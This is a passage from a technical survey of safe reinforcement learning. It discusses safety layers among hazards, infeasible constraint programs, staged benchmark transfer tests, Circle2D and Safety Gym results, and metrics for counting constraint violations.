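A designer could instead assign a cost to approaching a hazard. *AutoCost* (2023) tests a cost equal to the decrease in distance to the nearest hazard at each step, and zero when the agent moves away. An agent that goes from 0.5 to 0.1 away from a hazard and then passes safely would incur a total cost of 0.4 without committing a violation. With this cost, CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned less reward. Several other hand-designed costs also failed to combine zero violations with a satisfactory reward, and a cost that suited one algorithm could harm another. Changing the cost to suit a method can therefore affect the comparison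 as much as changing the environment does.

Even the true distance to the nearest hazard is less smooth among hazards than beside a wall. It has a kink wherever two hazards are equally close, and the direction to the nearest hazard changes abruptly there. In a wide corridor the kink runs along the middle, where the agent is safe anyway, but in a narrow gap the agent has to travel along it.

### Walls that stay where they are

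In the four walled tasks, the agent's position determines its distance from each wall, so a small network can learn this relation once and apply it in every episode. When the layout is randomised, position no longer determines the distance to each hazard. Suppose the same spot has a hazard on its right in half of the layouts and on its left in the other half. The danger signal's sensitivity to a push to the right is then +0.1 in some episodes and −0.1 in others. A network that takes only the position as input will fit the average, which is zero, and the layer will never act there.

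The agent therefore has to work out the geometry from its sensors at every step. A lidar might, for example, divide the surroundings into 16 equal sectors and report only the nearest object in each. Each sector would cover 22.5 degrees, making it 0.39 wide at a distance of 1, and two hazards in the same sector would look like one. The agent has to judge from such readings whether a gap is wide enough before it is too close to stop or turn.

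The Safety Gym failures in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) show how these problems combine. The paper's method uses a second policy to edit the actions of the first. In one episode, a robot car facing a crowd of obstacles drove back and forth for some time, then chose a path between two vases and misjudged the shape of one vase and how far away it was. In another, a robot picked up too much speed on a slippery floor, and its inertia carried it into a moving object. The paper suggests that the agents may not have explored enough similar situations, so the failures can't be attributed to the sensors alone.

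Randomisation also affects the data for the safety model. A thousand episodes of random actions can cover one small room quite thoroughly, but only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of ten hazards. They may also contain few of the situations that a trained policy tends to enter, such as fast runs through gaps. SafeRL-Kit therefore trains the linear model alongside the policy instead of once beforehand. Dalal and colleagues had found such joint training unnecessary in their rooms. Joint training lets the model learn from new situations as the policy reaches them, but only after it has made prediction errors there.

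### When no action is safe

The formula also assumes that some action satisfies all the constraints. Otherwise, the quadratic program is infeasible. Suppose an agent on a line is between two hazards whose edges are at 0 and 0.18, and the layer requires a margin of 0.1 from each. The agent would have to be at 0.10 or above and at 0.08 or below, which is impossible, even though 0.09 is clear of both hazards.

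The formula returns an answer even when there is no solution. If the agent is at 0.05, proposes to stay put, and moves 0.1 per unit of action, the formula moves it to 0.10, then back to 0.08, then to 0.10 again. An exact solver would report that there is no solution, and the designer must decide in advance what the agent does in that case.

Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, use slack variables. (The name is unfortunate. The slack in the walled tasks is a margin that tightens a constraint, whereas a slack variable loosens one.) Each constraint *i* gets a variable $\epsilon_i \ge 0$, the amount by which the solution may exceed the limit, and the program charges for it:

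$$\min_{a,\ \epsilon \ge 0}\ \lVert a - \mu(s)\rVert^2 + \rho \sum_i \epsilon_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{c}_i(s) + g_i^{\top} a \le C_i + \epsilon_i \ \text{ for all } i.$$

This program always has a solution. In the narrow gap, with a large penalty weight ρ, it moves the agent to 0.08 and leaves it there. The penalty counts only the total violation, which is 0.02 at every position from 0.08 to 0.10, so the program chooses the position closest to what the policy proposed. At 0.08, the whole violation falls on one hazard.

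If ρ is too low, the program can return an unsafe action even where a safe one exists. Suppose the only constraint is *a* ≤ 0.2 and the policy proposes 1. With ρ = 1, the program returns *a* = 0.5, because moving closer to the limit would add more to the objective than it would remove in penalty. With ρ at 1.6 or above, it returns 0.2. In general, the soft program matches the hard one wherever the hard one is feasible, provided that ρ exceeds the hard program's largest multiplier. That multiplier varies with the state and takes time to compute, so Sheebaelhamd and colleagues chose ρ = 1,000 by inspection.

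Three agents had to reach their targets without hitting one another. Under normal conditions, they had no collisions with either the hard or the soft version of the safety layer. One stress test added random disturbances, which led to infeasible conditions in 56.7% of episodes. Another started the agents in unsafe positions, which led to infeasible conditions in 20.9%. During training, agents with the hard version had about 58% as many collisions as agents with no safety layer under disturbances, and about 16% as many after unsafe starts. With the soft version, the figure was roughly 2% in both tests. The soft version earned clearly less reward than the hard one after unsafe starts, though not under disturbances. It does not guarantee zero violations, and the paper does not claim that the result extends to more complex environments.

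A feasible program does not guarantee safety either. If Cesareo and colleagues' solver finds no safe torque, the quadrotor carries out the policy's original action within the limits of its motors. The solver always found a solution in their tests, but when the quadrotor started far from its path, it still rolled to nearly 100 degrees, past its 60-degree limit. This may be partly because the program does not limit the size of the torque, so the solution can require more torque than the motors can deliver.

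Other researchers try to rule out infeasibility beforehand. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives sufficient conditions for feasibility with several unsafe sets, which may overlap. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) count a state as safe only if some sequence of actions keeps the agent safe from there on, which guarantees that a safe action always exists. To keep the computation manageable, they require all the sets to be closed and convex, but the free space of a room with a disc in it is not convex. A designer could cover that space with convex pieces, but the method would still need a way to choose between the pieces to the left and right of the disc.

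### The budget problem is linear in any room

CPO and Lagrangian methods, which work with a budget, do not need a convex safe set, because the convexity that matters for a constrained Markov decision process is not the convexity of the room.

The reason becomes clear if one describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. This description is its occupancy measure, μ(*s*, *a*), here with later steps discounted by a factor γ and the whole scaled to sum to 1. With starting probabilities $\rho_0$ and transition probabilities *P*, the problem is to choose μ ≥ 0 that solves

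$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\mu(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\mu(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d,$$

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'.$$

The last line balances the visits to each state against the visits that lead there. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) calls this the Bellman flow constraint and explains that it ensures μ belongs to an actual policy. Dividing μ(*s*, *a*) by the total for state *s* gives that policy's action probabilities. The objective and constraints are all linear in μ, so the problem is a linear program. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) traces the result to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Hazards change the values of *c*(*s*, *a*) but not the form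 of the problem.

Suppose that driving straight through a hazard gives a reward of 10 and a safety cost of 10, going round it gives a reward of 8 and no cost, and the limit on average cost is 5. An agent that picks each route half the time gets an average reward of 9 at an average cost of 5. Likewise, an agent that goes round the left side half the time and the right side half the time averages the visit frequencies of two safe routes, so it never enters the hazard. If it averaged the two directions instead, it would drive straight into the hazard.

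The mixture requires a policy that can choose at random. If the policy must be deterministic and these two routes are the only options, the best result within the budget is 8. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that the occupancy-measure problem is non-convex for deterministic policies. There is still no duality gap under the paper's assumptions about continuous spaces, but proving this takes a different argument. A duality gap is a difference between the best constrained value and the value a Lagrangian method would reach with ideal penalty weights and perfect optimisation.

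Practical algorithms adjust a neural network instead of solving the linear program, which can be too large. The program has one variable for each pair of state and action, so a grid of 10,000 positions with eight moves needs 80,000 variables, which is manageable. But if ten hazards are placed at random on that grid, the state has to include their layout, and there are more than 10³³ layouts. When the algorithms adjust a network, expected reward and cost are not linear in the policy, so non-convex geometry can cause problems in three ways.

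One assumption is that the agent explores enough to find the reward. An agent that runs into hazards early in training may learn to avoid them before it has ever found the reward behind them. Another is that the available policies can closely approximate the rest. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the duality gap is zero when all policies are available, but with a limited family of policies the gap depends on how well that family can represent the others. A common choice, a bell-shaped distribution around one preferred action, cannot represent "left or right, but not straight on" because its peak would lie in the middle.

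The third concerns local optima. Suppose a policy has learned to pass a disc on the left, by a route of length 1.2, when the route on the right has length 0.9. Each training update shifts the path only slightly. Every path between the two routes crosses the disc and incurs cost, so an algorithm that is good at keeping cost low will stay on the left. In an empty room, the intermediate paths would incur no cost, and the policy could move gradually to the shorter route.

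## Reproducing the result and adding difficulty one step at a time

When a safety layer fails among hazards, the method may be unsuited to hazards, or the code may contain a mistake. A researcher who has run the code only in the hazard environment can't tell which. The first experiment in a transfer test should therefore repeat the published experiment in its original environment.

A sign error is easier to catch in Ball-1D than in a room full of hazards. For a ball at 0.88, with a limit of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.1, the layer should reduce a proposed action of +1 to 0.2. If the code adds the correction instead of subtracting it, the layer returns 1.8 and drives the ball into the wall. Somebody would notice this in Ball-1D within a few episodes. In a room with ten hazards, where an agent in training hits things anyway, the same error could be mistaken for a weakness of the method.

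A low violation count in the original room doesn't prove that the code is right. The Ball targets are well away from the walls, so there would be few violations late in training even if the safety layer did nothing. A stricter check is to run the layer with a policy that always pushes towards the same wall. The comparison methods need repeating too. If agents trained with reward shaping never hit a wall in the new code, the new room is probably easier than the original.

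### What public reimplementations obtained

Several people have published their own code for the safety layer, none of it peer-reviewed. *Safe-Explorer*, by the GitHub user AgrawalAmey, includes no results. Another repository, *safe explorer*, began as a copy of that code, but its developer then rewrote most of the learning algorithm, the layer and the tasks. It collects data from 1,000 episodes, as Dalal and colleagues did, but adds a "correction scale" of 5.0 that is not in their formula.

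If that number multiplies the correction, as its name suggests, the correction in the example above grows from 0.8 to 4, and the layer returns −3 instead of 0.2. Even if the simulator limits this to −1, the ball retreats to 0.78 when it could safely have advanced to 0.90. This is harmless in an empty room, but between two hazards, a push five times too strong away from one could send the agent into the other. Zero violations with this setting would not reproduce the published result, and a failure among hazards might come from the setting alone.

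In one project, students ran the layer on tasks including Ball and Spaceship, and they claim zero violations in only some of their environments. Their code may have a fault, or the published result may depend on details they did not match.

The fullest account is Basler's (2021) master's thesis, *Safe Exploration with Safety Layer and reward shaping*, which rebuilt the safety layer and first tested it on a cart that balances a pole while moving along a rail. The cart had to stay between the left and right edges of the screen. Over three runs with the layer, the agent learned to balance the pole and never crossed an edge during training. Without the layer, it crossed the edges many times before it learned.

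This agrees with the published result, although the cart is not one of the four original tasks. The constraint is also easy to satisfy, because crossing an edge ends the episode and stops the reward. As Basler points out, the best policy for balancing the pole is already safe, and the agent without the layer eventually found it too.

Basler then moved the layer to level 1 of Safety Gym's Goal task, where a robot drives to a series of targets among eight circular hazards. Over all of training, the agent committed about as many violations with the layer as without it, and more when the margin was badly tuned.

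The move put hazards in the interior, but it also changed the line to a plane and the fixed layout to random ones. The agent used lidar instead of knowing the cart's position directly, and it had separate controls for turning and driving instead of a push along a rail. Violations no longer ended the episode. Basler kept the type of safety signal the same by replacing Safety Gym's cost of 0 or 1 with the distance to the nearest obstacle. The missing warning signal was therefore not the cause, but any of the other changes could have been, alone or together.

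### Seven stages from a room to a robot

The cause is easier to find if a researcher approaches the hard environment in stages. The sequence below starts with a ball in a square room. The action sets the ball's velocity, and the agent receives exact values for all positions.

1. Walls. This stage stands for the reference result. A failure here points to a coding fault, an unsuitable setting, or a published result that was fragile to begin with.

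2. Walls with inertia. The room stays the same, but the action now sets a force. If violations appear, the layer is probably reacting too late. Halving the ball's top speed cuts its stopping distance to a quarter, so if the violations then disappear, stopping distance was very likely the reason.

3. One hazard. The ball without inertia returns, and a disc goes in the middle of the room, with starts and targets on opposite sides so that most direct routes cross it. An agent that enters the disc has a faulty prediction or too weak a constraint. An agent that halts in front of it is safe but stuck. A violation count alone would rate the stuck agent as a success.

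4. Several hazards. Four discs of radius 0.1 replace one of radius 0.2. They cover the same area but leave gaps between them, so a new failure probably comes from the gaps. Solving the full quadratic program, in place of the formula that allows one active constraint, shows whether the formula is to blame.

5. Random layouts. The discs change places every episode, and the agent receives their exact positions. If it does well on the layouts it trained on and badly on new ones, it has memorised them. If it does badly on both, it may need a larger network or more training.

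6. Lidar. Distance readings replace the exact positions. A failure now suggests that the agent lacks information. Giving the exact positions back to the safety layer but not to the policy, and then the other way round, shows which of them needs it.

7. A harder robot. A car or a walking robot replaces the ball. If it fails even in an empty room, with no cost to worry about, the difficulty lies in controlling the robot and has little to do with safety.

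When layouts are first randomized, the agent needs exact hazard positions. If lidar were introduced at the same time, it would be unclear whether a failure came from the layouts or the sensing.

Changing the robot can affect a safety layer even when the new robot is no harder to drive. Ray and colleagues warn that methods that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one can be sensitive to how a robot's actions are defined. Suppose two motors both push a robot towards a hazard, the policy proposes (1, 1), and safety requires $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$. The nearest safe action is (0.5, 0.5). If the designer instead measures the second motor's action in units half as large, the same proposal becomes (1, 2), and the nearest safe action is (0.2, 1.6), which is (0.2, 0.8) in the old units. The layer now restrains mainly the first motor, although nothing physical has changed.

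Safety Gym's simplest robot, Point, has one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Turning hardly changes its distance to a hazard within a single step, so the sensitivity to turning in a one-step linear model will be near zero. The layer can then brake the robot but not steer it. A ball that meets a disc off-centre slides slowly round it, whereas Point stops until its policy outputs a turn.

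Each stage needs two controls. The first is an agent trained without the constraint, which should violate it often, as in the Circle task of Achiam and colleagues. The second is a hand-written route planner that knows the whole layout, which should reach the target safely. If the planner can't, there may be no safe route, and the agent's failure shouldn't be attributed to the algorithm.

Each stage also needs fresh tuning. In *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, Gronauer (2022) tested four constrained algorithms on sixteen tasks and found that no single configuration met the cost limits consistently across them, so each task needed its own search. If an algorithm fails with its old settings, the failure may show only that the settings don't carry over. Gronauer tried nine settings per constrained algorithm in each task, with four random seeds per setting, for a total of 36 runs. Doing the same at all seven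 stages would take 252 runs per algorithm. That is practical with a ball in a room, and faster simulators are making it practical elsewhere. *CRAX*, which runs both simulation and training on a graphics processor, trains up to 200 times as fast as comparable suites on ordinary processors. In its tests, the confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that, which suggests that five is a sensible number.

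Changing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when two factors are combined. A layer may work when a ball with inertia approaches a wall and when a ball without inertia approaches a disc, yet fail when a ball with inertia approaches a disc. The simplest way to check for this is to test the ball with and without inertia, each with and without a disc. Testing every combination of the six additions would take 64 environments, so it makes sense to test only pairs that could plausibly interact.

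### Circle2D: one disc with more and more dead ends

Circle2D is the nearest thing to a published test of geometry alone. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) introduced it as a quick test for new algorithms, alongside a metric for long runs of unsafe steps. An agent moves in a plane with one large circular cost region. It starts to the right of the circle and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre, which it cannot reach safely. A corridor cut into the circle from the left leads to the best safe position. The agent therefore has to go round the circle and enter from the left, although the reward favours moving straight ahead.

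Episodes last 50 steps, an unsafe step costs 1, and the cost limit is 5. There are four levels:

- At level 0 the cost region is solid. If the agent tries to enter, the environment undoes the move and charges a cost of 1.
- Level 1 has the same shape, but the agent can pass through the region at a cost of 1 per step.
- Levels 2 and 3 cut further pieces out of the region, more at level 3 than at level 2. These pockets are safe and bring the agent closer to the centre than the outer edge does, but they are dead ends.

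The pockets are local optima. From inside one, every small change of position either moves the agent away from the centre or takes it into the cost region. To do better, the agent has to back out, accept less reward for a while and go round to the corridor. Each cut enlarges the safe set by removing part of the cost region, but it also makes the task harder, so the area covered by hazards is a poor measure of difficulty.

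Eckel and colleagues trained five algorithms for a million steps each, with three seeds. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian learn only from data the current policy has just collected. The other three build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses older data. SAC-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty weight, SAC-LB replaces that weight with a smoothed barrier function, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes instead of the overall average. The table gives the trained policies' average return, then their average cost.

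| Algorithm | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −21.3 / 11.6 | −4.7 / 9.4 | −4.2 / 9.0 | −4.4 / 9.0 |
| CPO | −21.7 / 19.6 | −25.3 / 7.0 | −22.3 / 4.9 | −19.2 / 8.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | −14.5 / 0 | −13.7 / 3.3 | −7.5 / 6.3 | −14.1 / 6.3 |
| SAC-LB | −15.8 / 0 | −15.6 / 0.5 | −14.2 / 0 | −14.0 / 0 |
| WCSAC | −19.0 / 1.7 | −18.1 / 0.3 | −11.6 / 3.5 | −15.4 / 0.0 |

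The paper prints TRPO-Lagrangian's return at level 1 as +4.68, presumably omitting a minus sign, since the algorithm's returns at the next two levels are close to −4. The best safe route earns a discounted return between −11 and −12, depending on the start and the level.

At level 0, only SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-LB had runs that ended in the corridor. At level 1, only SAC-LB reached it within the cost limit. At levels 2 and 3, no algorithm settled there safely.

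A reader could not tell this from the averages alone, because SAC-LB's return improves slightly from level 1 to level 3 and its cost falls to zero. An agent can get a higher return at level 3 by getting stuck in a better spot, since a pocket nearer the centre gives more reward than a place outside the circle. Anyone who compares levels needs to record where the agent ends up, or at least compare its return with the best safe return.

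Averaging over seeds also hides differences between runs. WCSAC's average cost of 3.5 at level 2 is within the limit of 5, but Eckel and colleagues report that its runs varied widely. Some ignored the cost region, and others ended in a pocket at a cost of 0. One run with a cost of about 10.5 and two with a cost of 0 would give the same average, even though one of the three policies would be far over the limit.

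Between levels 0 and 1, Circle2D keeps the region's shape but stops it being solid. TRPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of −21.3 when the region blocked it and about −4.7 when it could cut through. Each crossing incurs a safety cost of about 9, which breaks the limit of 5 but would have satisfied a limit of 10. The outcome therefore depends on the hazard's width relative to the limit, as well as on the algorithm.

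The comparison from level 1 to level 3 is much cleaner because only the cuts change. The cost limit, the episode length and each algorithm's listed settings stay the same. But the circle is present at every level, so the safe set is always non-convex and Circle2D has no equivalent of the empty room. The results show that algorithms that can handle a simpler obstacle may still fail when there are dead ends, but they don't show what happens when the first obstacle is added. Even the finding about dead ends is provisional, because it rests on three seeds and the algorithms were not tuned separately for each level.

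The environment's code has options for running some of the missing comparisons. A user can change the height of the corridor, make the region solid or open, give reward only inside the corridor and pockets, or end the episode at the first cost. Testing with and without this last option would show how much an algorithm benefits from the termination rule that Dalal and colleagues used.

### Where the larger suites fit

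The established suites combine several of the seven stages. Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, adds robots, tasks and algorithms. The table compares the main suites.

| Suite | Geometry | Dynamics | Sensing | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, level 0 | no unsafe elements and no cost | Point, a wheeled car or a four-legged robot | lidar and motion sensors | new layout each episode |
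| Safety Gym, level 1 | hazards in the interior; some tasks add moving objects | as level 0 | as level 0 | as level 0 |
| Safety Gym, level 2 | more hazards, with further obstacles in some tasks | as level 0 | as level 0 | as level 0 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, Circle and Run | boundaries; Run also has a speed limit | ball, car, drone or four-legged robot | the robot's own state and task information | starting state |
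| Bullet-Safety-Gym, Gather and Reach | bombs or obstacles in the interior | as Circle and Run | adds sensing of nearby obstacles | new layout each episode |
| safe-control-gym | limits on states and control inputs | cart with a pole, or a quadrotor | the system's state | starting state and physical properties |
| Safety-Gymnasium | boundaries, hazards or speed limits, depending on the task | Safety Gym's robots and others | lidar or images | new layouts in navigation tasks |
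| *CRAX* | boundaries, hazards, or limits on speed, height and contact | eight robot bodies | lidar and compass, or images | three difficulty levels per task |

Safety Gym's level 0 has no cost, and so no constraint to satisfy, which means it tests only whether the agent can learn the task. Level 1 adds hazards to an environment that already has random layouts and lidar, so the first constrained test combines stages 3 to 6. The eighteen constrained benchmark environments don't include the walls-only stage, although the code includes a Circle task for debugging.

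The step to level 2 also changes more than density. In the Goal task, the number of hazards rises only from eight to ten, but the number of vases rises from one to ten, and the robot must no longer touch them, whereas in level 1 it may hit the vase freely. Vases are solid and can move when the robot bumps into them, so an algorithm that does worse at level 2 may do so because of the vases rather than the two extra hazards.

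Bullet-Safety-Gym has both boundary tasks and obstacle tasks for the same four robots, which makes it the more convenient suite for comparing walls with hazards. Each robot's episodes are the same length in every task, but its cost limit can differ. For the ball, whose episodes last 250 steps, the limit is 25 in Circle, 10 in Reach and 0.2 in Gather. The ball may therefore spend 10% of its time outside the boundary in Circle but only 4% touching obstacles in Reach, and in Gather it may hit one bomb every five episodes on average. The four-legged robot has a limit of 25 in both Circle and Reach, so those two tasks are better matched for it, although their rewards and sensing still differ.

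The levels in CRAX have a similar complication. In its Point Goal task, higher levels add more hazards of more kinds and also shrink the goals, so an agent that earns less reward at level 3 may be having trouble with the hazards or with the smaller goals. Its Spider Lift task is closer to a controlled sequence, since each level requires a many-legged robot to keep one more leg off the ground, but the task doesn't involve obstacles.

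Two other suites, GUARD and HASARD, are more useful for testing breadth than for finding why an algorithm fails. GUARD applies a set of algorithms derived from TRPO to a broad range of tasks and robots. HASARD runs in the engine of a first-person shooter game, where the agent learns from images. Moving an algorithm directly from controlling a ball in a room to HASARD would change the sensing, dynamics and geometry at once.

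### Making a hard benchmark easier again

Researchers often simplify benchmarks, so readers can't judge how hard a test was from the benchmark's name alone. In their 2022 paper introducing the algorithm CVPO, Liu and colleagues fixed the layouts and shortened the episodes in their Safety Gym experiments. Such changes are reasonable when computing time is limited, but they remove difficulty added at particular stages of the sequence.

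With a fixed layout, the agent can memorise one safe path and needs its lidar much less. Ray and colleagues randomised the layouts to prevent this. A result from fixed layouts therefore belongs at stage 4 (several hazards in known places), even if the robot carries a lidar.

If the limit on violations stays the same, a shorter episode makes it looser. Halving the episode, for example, doubles the share of steps an agent may spend in hazards. Scaling the limit in proportion corrects for this only if violations are spread evenly across the episode. If an agent makes most of its mistakes near the start, before it gets clear of the nearest hazards, the scaled limit would be harder to meet than the original.

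For later experiments, Basler also removed the harmless vase from level 1 and ended each evaluation episode as soon as the robot reached a target. In the standard Goal task, a new target then appears, and the robot may have to pass through a different group of hazards to reach it. Ending the episode at the first target gives the robot fewer chances to make a mistake.

The same simplifications can help explain a failure in the full benchmark. Safety Gym's environment builder lets users choose the robot, the sensors, the number of objects and where they appear, so a researcher can work backwards through the stages by first fixing the layout, then supplying exact hazard positions, then removing hazards until one is left. If the algorithm recovers once the layout is fixed, for instance, the researcher should check how well the policy and the safety model generalise before working on the correction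 formula.

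## Measuring safety so that two environments can be compared

A researcher learns little from testing an algorithm in progressively harder environments if the definition of "safe" changes between them, as it often does in published work. A robot that touches a hazard for 25 steps in every episode meets the limit that Ray and colleagues set in Safety Gym, but it would fail every episode under the counting rule that Dalal and colleagues used for the safety layer. Part of the difference between zero violations in a walled room and an average cost of 25 among hazards therefore comes from how violations are counted.

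### Return, cost and cost rate

Ray and colleagues track three quantities. The final return $J_r$ and the final episodic cost $J_c$ are the average reward and average cost per episode at the end of training. The cost rate covers the whole of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total number of training steps}}.$$

With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, an agent whose average episode cost equals the limit has a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. In general, training episodes met the limit *d* on average if $\rho_c T_{\text{ep}} \le d$, where $T_{\text{ep}}$ is the average episode length.

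The final cost describes the policy that might be deployed, and the cost rate describes the damage done while learning it. For example, an agent that incurs a cost of 200 per episode for the first half of training and none afterwards has a final cost of 0 but a cost rate of 0.1, four times the rate of an agent exactly at the cost limit.

Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate "potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. The rate counts all cost, not just cost above the limit, because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. It also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, although a very long run can dilute a bad start. This is a problem in a transfer test because harder environments usually need more training. An agent that takes 100,000 unsafe steps while learning and none afterwards has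 a cost rate of 0.01 over ten million steps but 0.001 over a hundred million.

### What normalised scores can compare

To average results over many environments, Ray and colleagues compare each algorithm with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that they trained without any constraint. The normalised violation is

$$\bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\ J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\ J_{\text{PPO}} - d)},$$

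where $J_{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's final cost in the same environment and ε is 10⁻⁶, which prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the algorithm met the limit, and a score of 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. They also divide each algorithm's return and cost rate by PPO's.

Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, and at level 1 an algorithm takes 40 and PPO takes 60. The algorithm's score is its excess over the limit divided by PPO's excess, or 15/35 = 0.43. If the algorithm takes 100 unsafe steps at level 2 and PPO takes 200, the score is still 0.43 (75/175), even though the algorithm's excess has grown from 15 steps to 75. If the algorithm had still taken 40 at level 2, its score would have fallen to 0.09, which looks like an improvement even though the algorithm is no safer.

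The score also breaks down where hazards are sparse. If PPO's cost is 20, the denominator is ε, and an algorithm with a cost of 26 scores a million.

Normalised return, which divides an algorithm's return by PPO's, has a related problem. PPO drives straight through hazards, so detours don't reduce its return. In a dense room, even the best safe route may have a much lower return than PPO, so an algorithm that finds that route will seem to have got worse. It would be fairer to divide by the return of a hand-written planner that avoids all the hazards.

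Normalised violations can therefore rank algorithms within one environment, where every algorithm has the same denominator. Across difficulty levels, they show only an algorithm's excess as a share of PPO's. To find out whether the algorithm has become less safe, a researcher should compare raw costs, with the same limit, episode length and definition of an unsafe step. Raw costs are also flawed in dense layouts, because Safety Gym's combined cost is 1 for an unsafe step whether the robot touches one vase or three.

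### Different behaviour at the same cost rate

Ray and colleagues concede that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady run, although the steady one is clearly preferable. This matters most for Lagrangian methods, which tend to swing. A common rule updates the penalty weight λ by

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where η is a step size. Suppose *d* is 25, η is 0.01, λ starts at 0, and cost falls from 65 to 45 to 25 over three updates. The weight goes to 0.4, then 0.6, and stays at 0.6. It is at its highest just when the cost reaches the limit, so the agent goes on becoming more cautious. Cost then drops below the limit, the weight shrinks, and eventually cost rises again.

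Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add terms that respond to how far cost exceeds its limit and how fast it is rising, which reduces the swings. But Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, still list delayed correction as a common weakness of methods that adjust a policy and a penalty weight together.

A cost rate also cannot distinguish many brief violations from a single long one. For this, Eckel and colleagues propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC (their abstract also prints it as EMMC). For each episode τ in a batch *D*, they take the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $m_\tau$, and divide it by the episode's length, $l_\tau$. They keep the largest value in the batch and average over batches:

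$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big].$$

They calculate this separately for each third of training. They can also average over only the worst batches, such as the worst 10%, to focus on the most dangerous behaviour.

The table shows three invented training runs with 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25. In runs B and C, the policy's cost alternates between 0 and 40 from one batch to the next. The EMCC column uses the worst 10% of batches.

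| Run | Cost per episode | Form of the violations | Cost rate | EMCC | Batches over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 20 | ten clips of 2 steps | 0.02 | 0.002 | none |
| B | 0 and 40 in turn | twenty clips of 2 steps | 0.02 | 0.002 | half |
| C | 0 and 40 in turn | one crossing of 40 steps | 0.02 | 0.04 | half |

EMCC distinguishes the long crossings in run C from the short clips in run A, although the two runs have the same cost rate. It doesn't detect oscillation, since the oscillating run B gets the same score as the steady run A. The share of batches over the limit does detect oscillation, so a comparison needs both EMCC and this share.

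A similar case occurred at the hardest level of Circle2D, the task with one large circular hazard and several dead ends. CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. In a 50-step episode, these values correspond to unbroken violations lasting about 10 and 25 steps, respectively.

Batch size also affects EMCC, because the largest of ten values is usually higher than a single value. Suppose one episode in 100 contains a violation lasting half the episode, and the others contain none. Averaged over the worst 10% of batches, EMCC is about 0.48 with ten episodes per batch and 0.05 with one. In Circle2D, CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collected one. This biased the comparison against CPO, but CPO still came out safer.

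A low EMCC does not mean that a policy is safe. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest values late in training at three of the four levels because it cut straight through the hazard. Its unsafe runs were short but still broke the cost limit.

### The choice of cost limit

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit mixes up two things: how much harm is acceptable, and a setting that makes an algorithm train well. Where a collision would be a catastrophe, they say, the limit should be zero. They measure the trained policy over *N* episodes, where $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the return and cost of episode *i*:

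$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i = 0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0].$$

$\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$ is 1 if episode $i$ had no cost and 0 otherwise. Safety probability is therefore the share of episodes without a violation, and safe reward is the average return when every unsafe episode counts as zero. The robot that clips a hazard for 25 steps per episode scores zero on both.

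Safety probability depends on episode length. An agent with an independent 5% chance of a violation in every 100 steps completes 88% of 250-step episodes safely, but only 60% of 1,000-step episodes. Safe reward is misleading when returns are negative. An agent that earns −2 in every episode has a safe reward of −2 if it is always safe and −1 if half its episodes are unsafe, so it scores higher when it is less safe. Wagner and colleagues mark negative values of this metric in their results, and these values are unreliable for ranking algorithms.

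They also retrained four existing algorithms with a limit of 15 instead of 0. Two are Lagrangian methods (TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO), and the other two are CPO and its variant C-TRPO. The table gives their safety probabilities in Car Circle, where a car must stay within boundaries, and Point Goal, where a simpler robot drives among hazards.

| Algorithm | Car Circle, limit 0 | Car Circle, limit 15 | Point Goal, limit 0 | Point Goal, limit 15 |
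|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| RCPO | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| CPO | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C-TRPO | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

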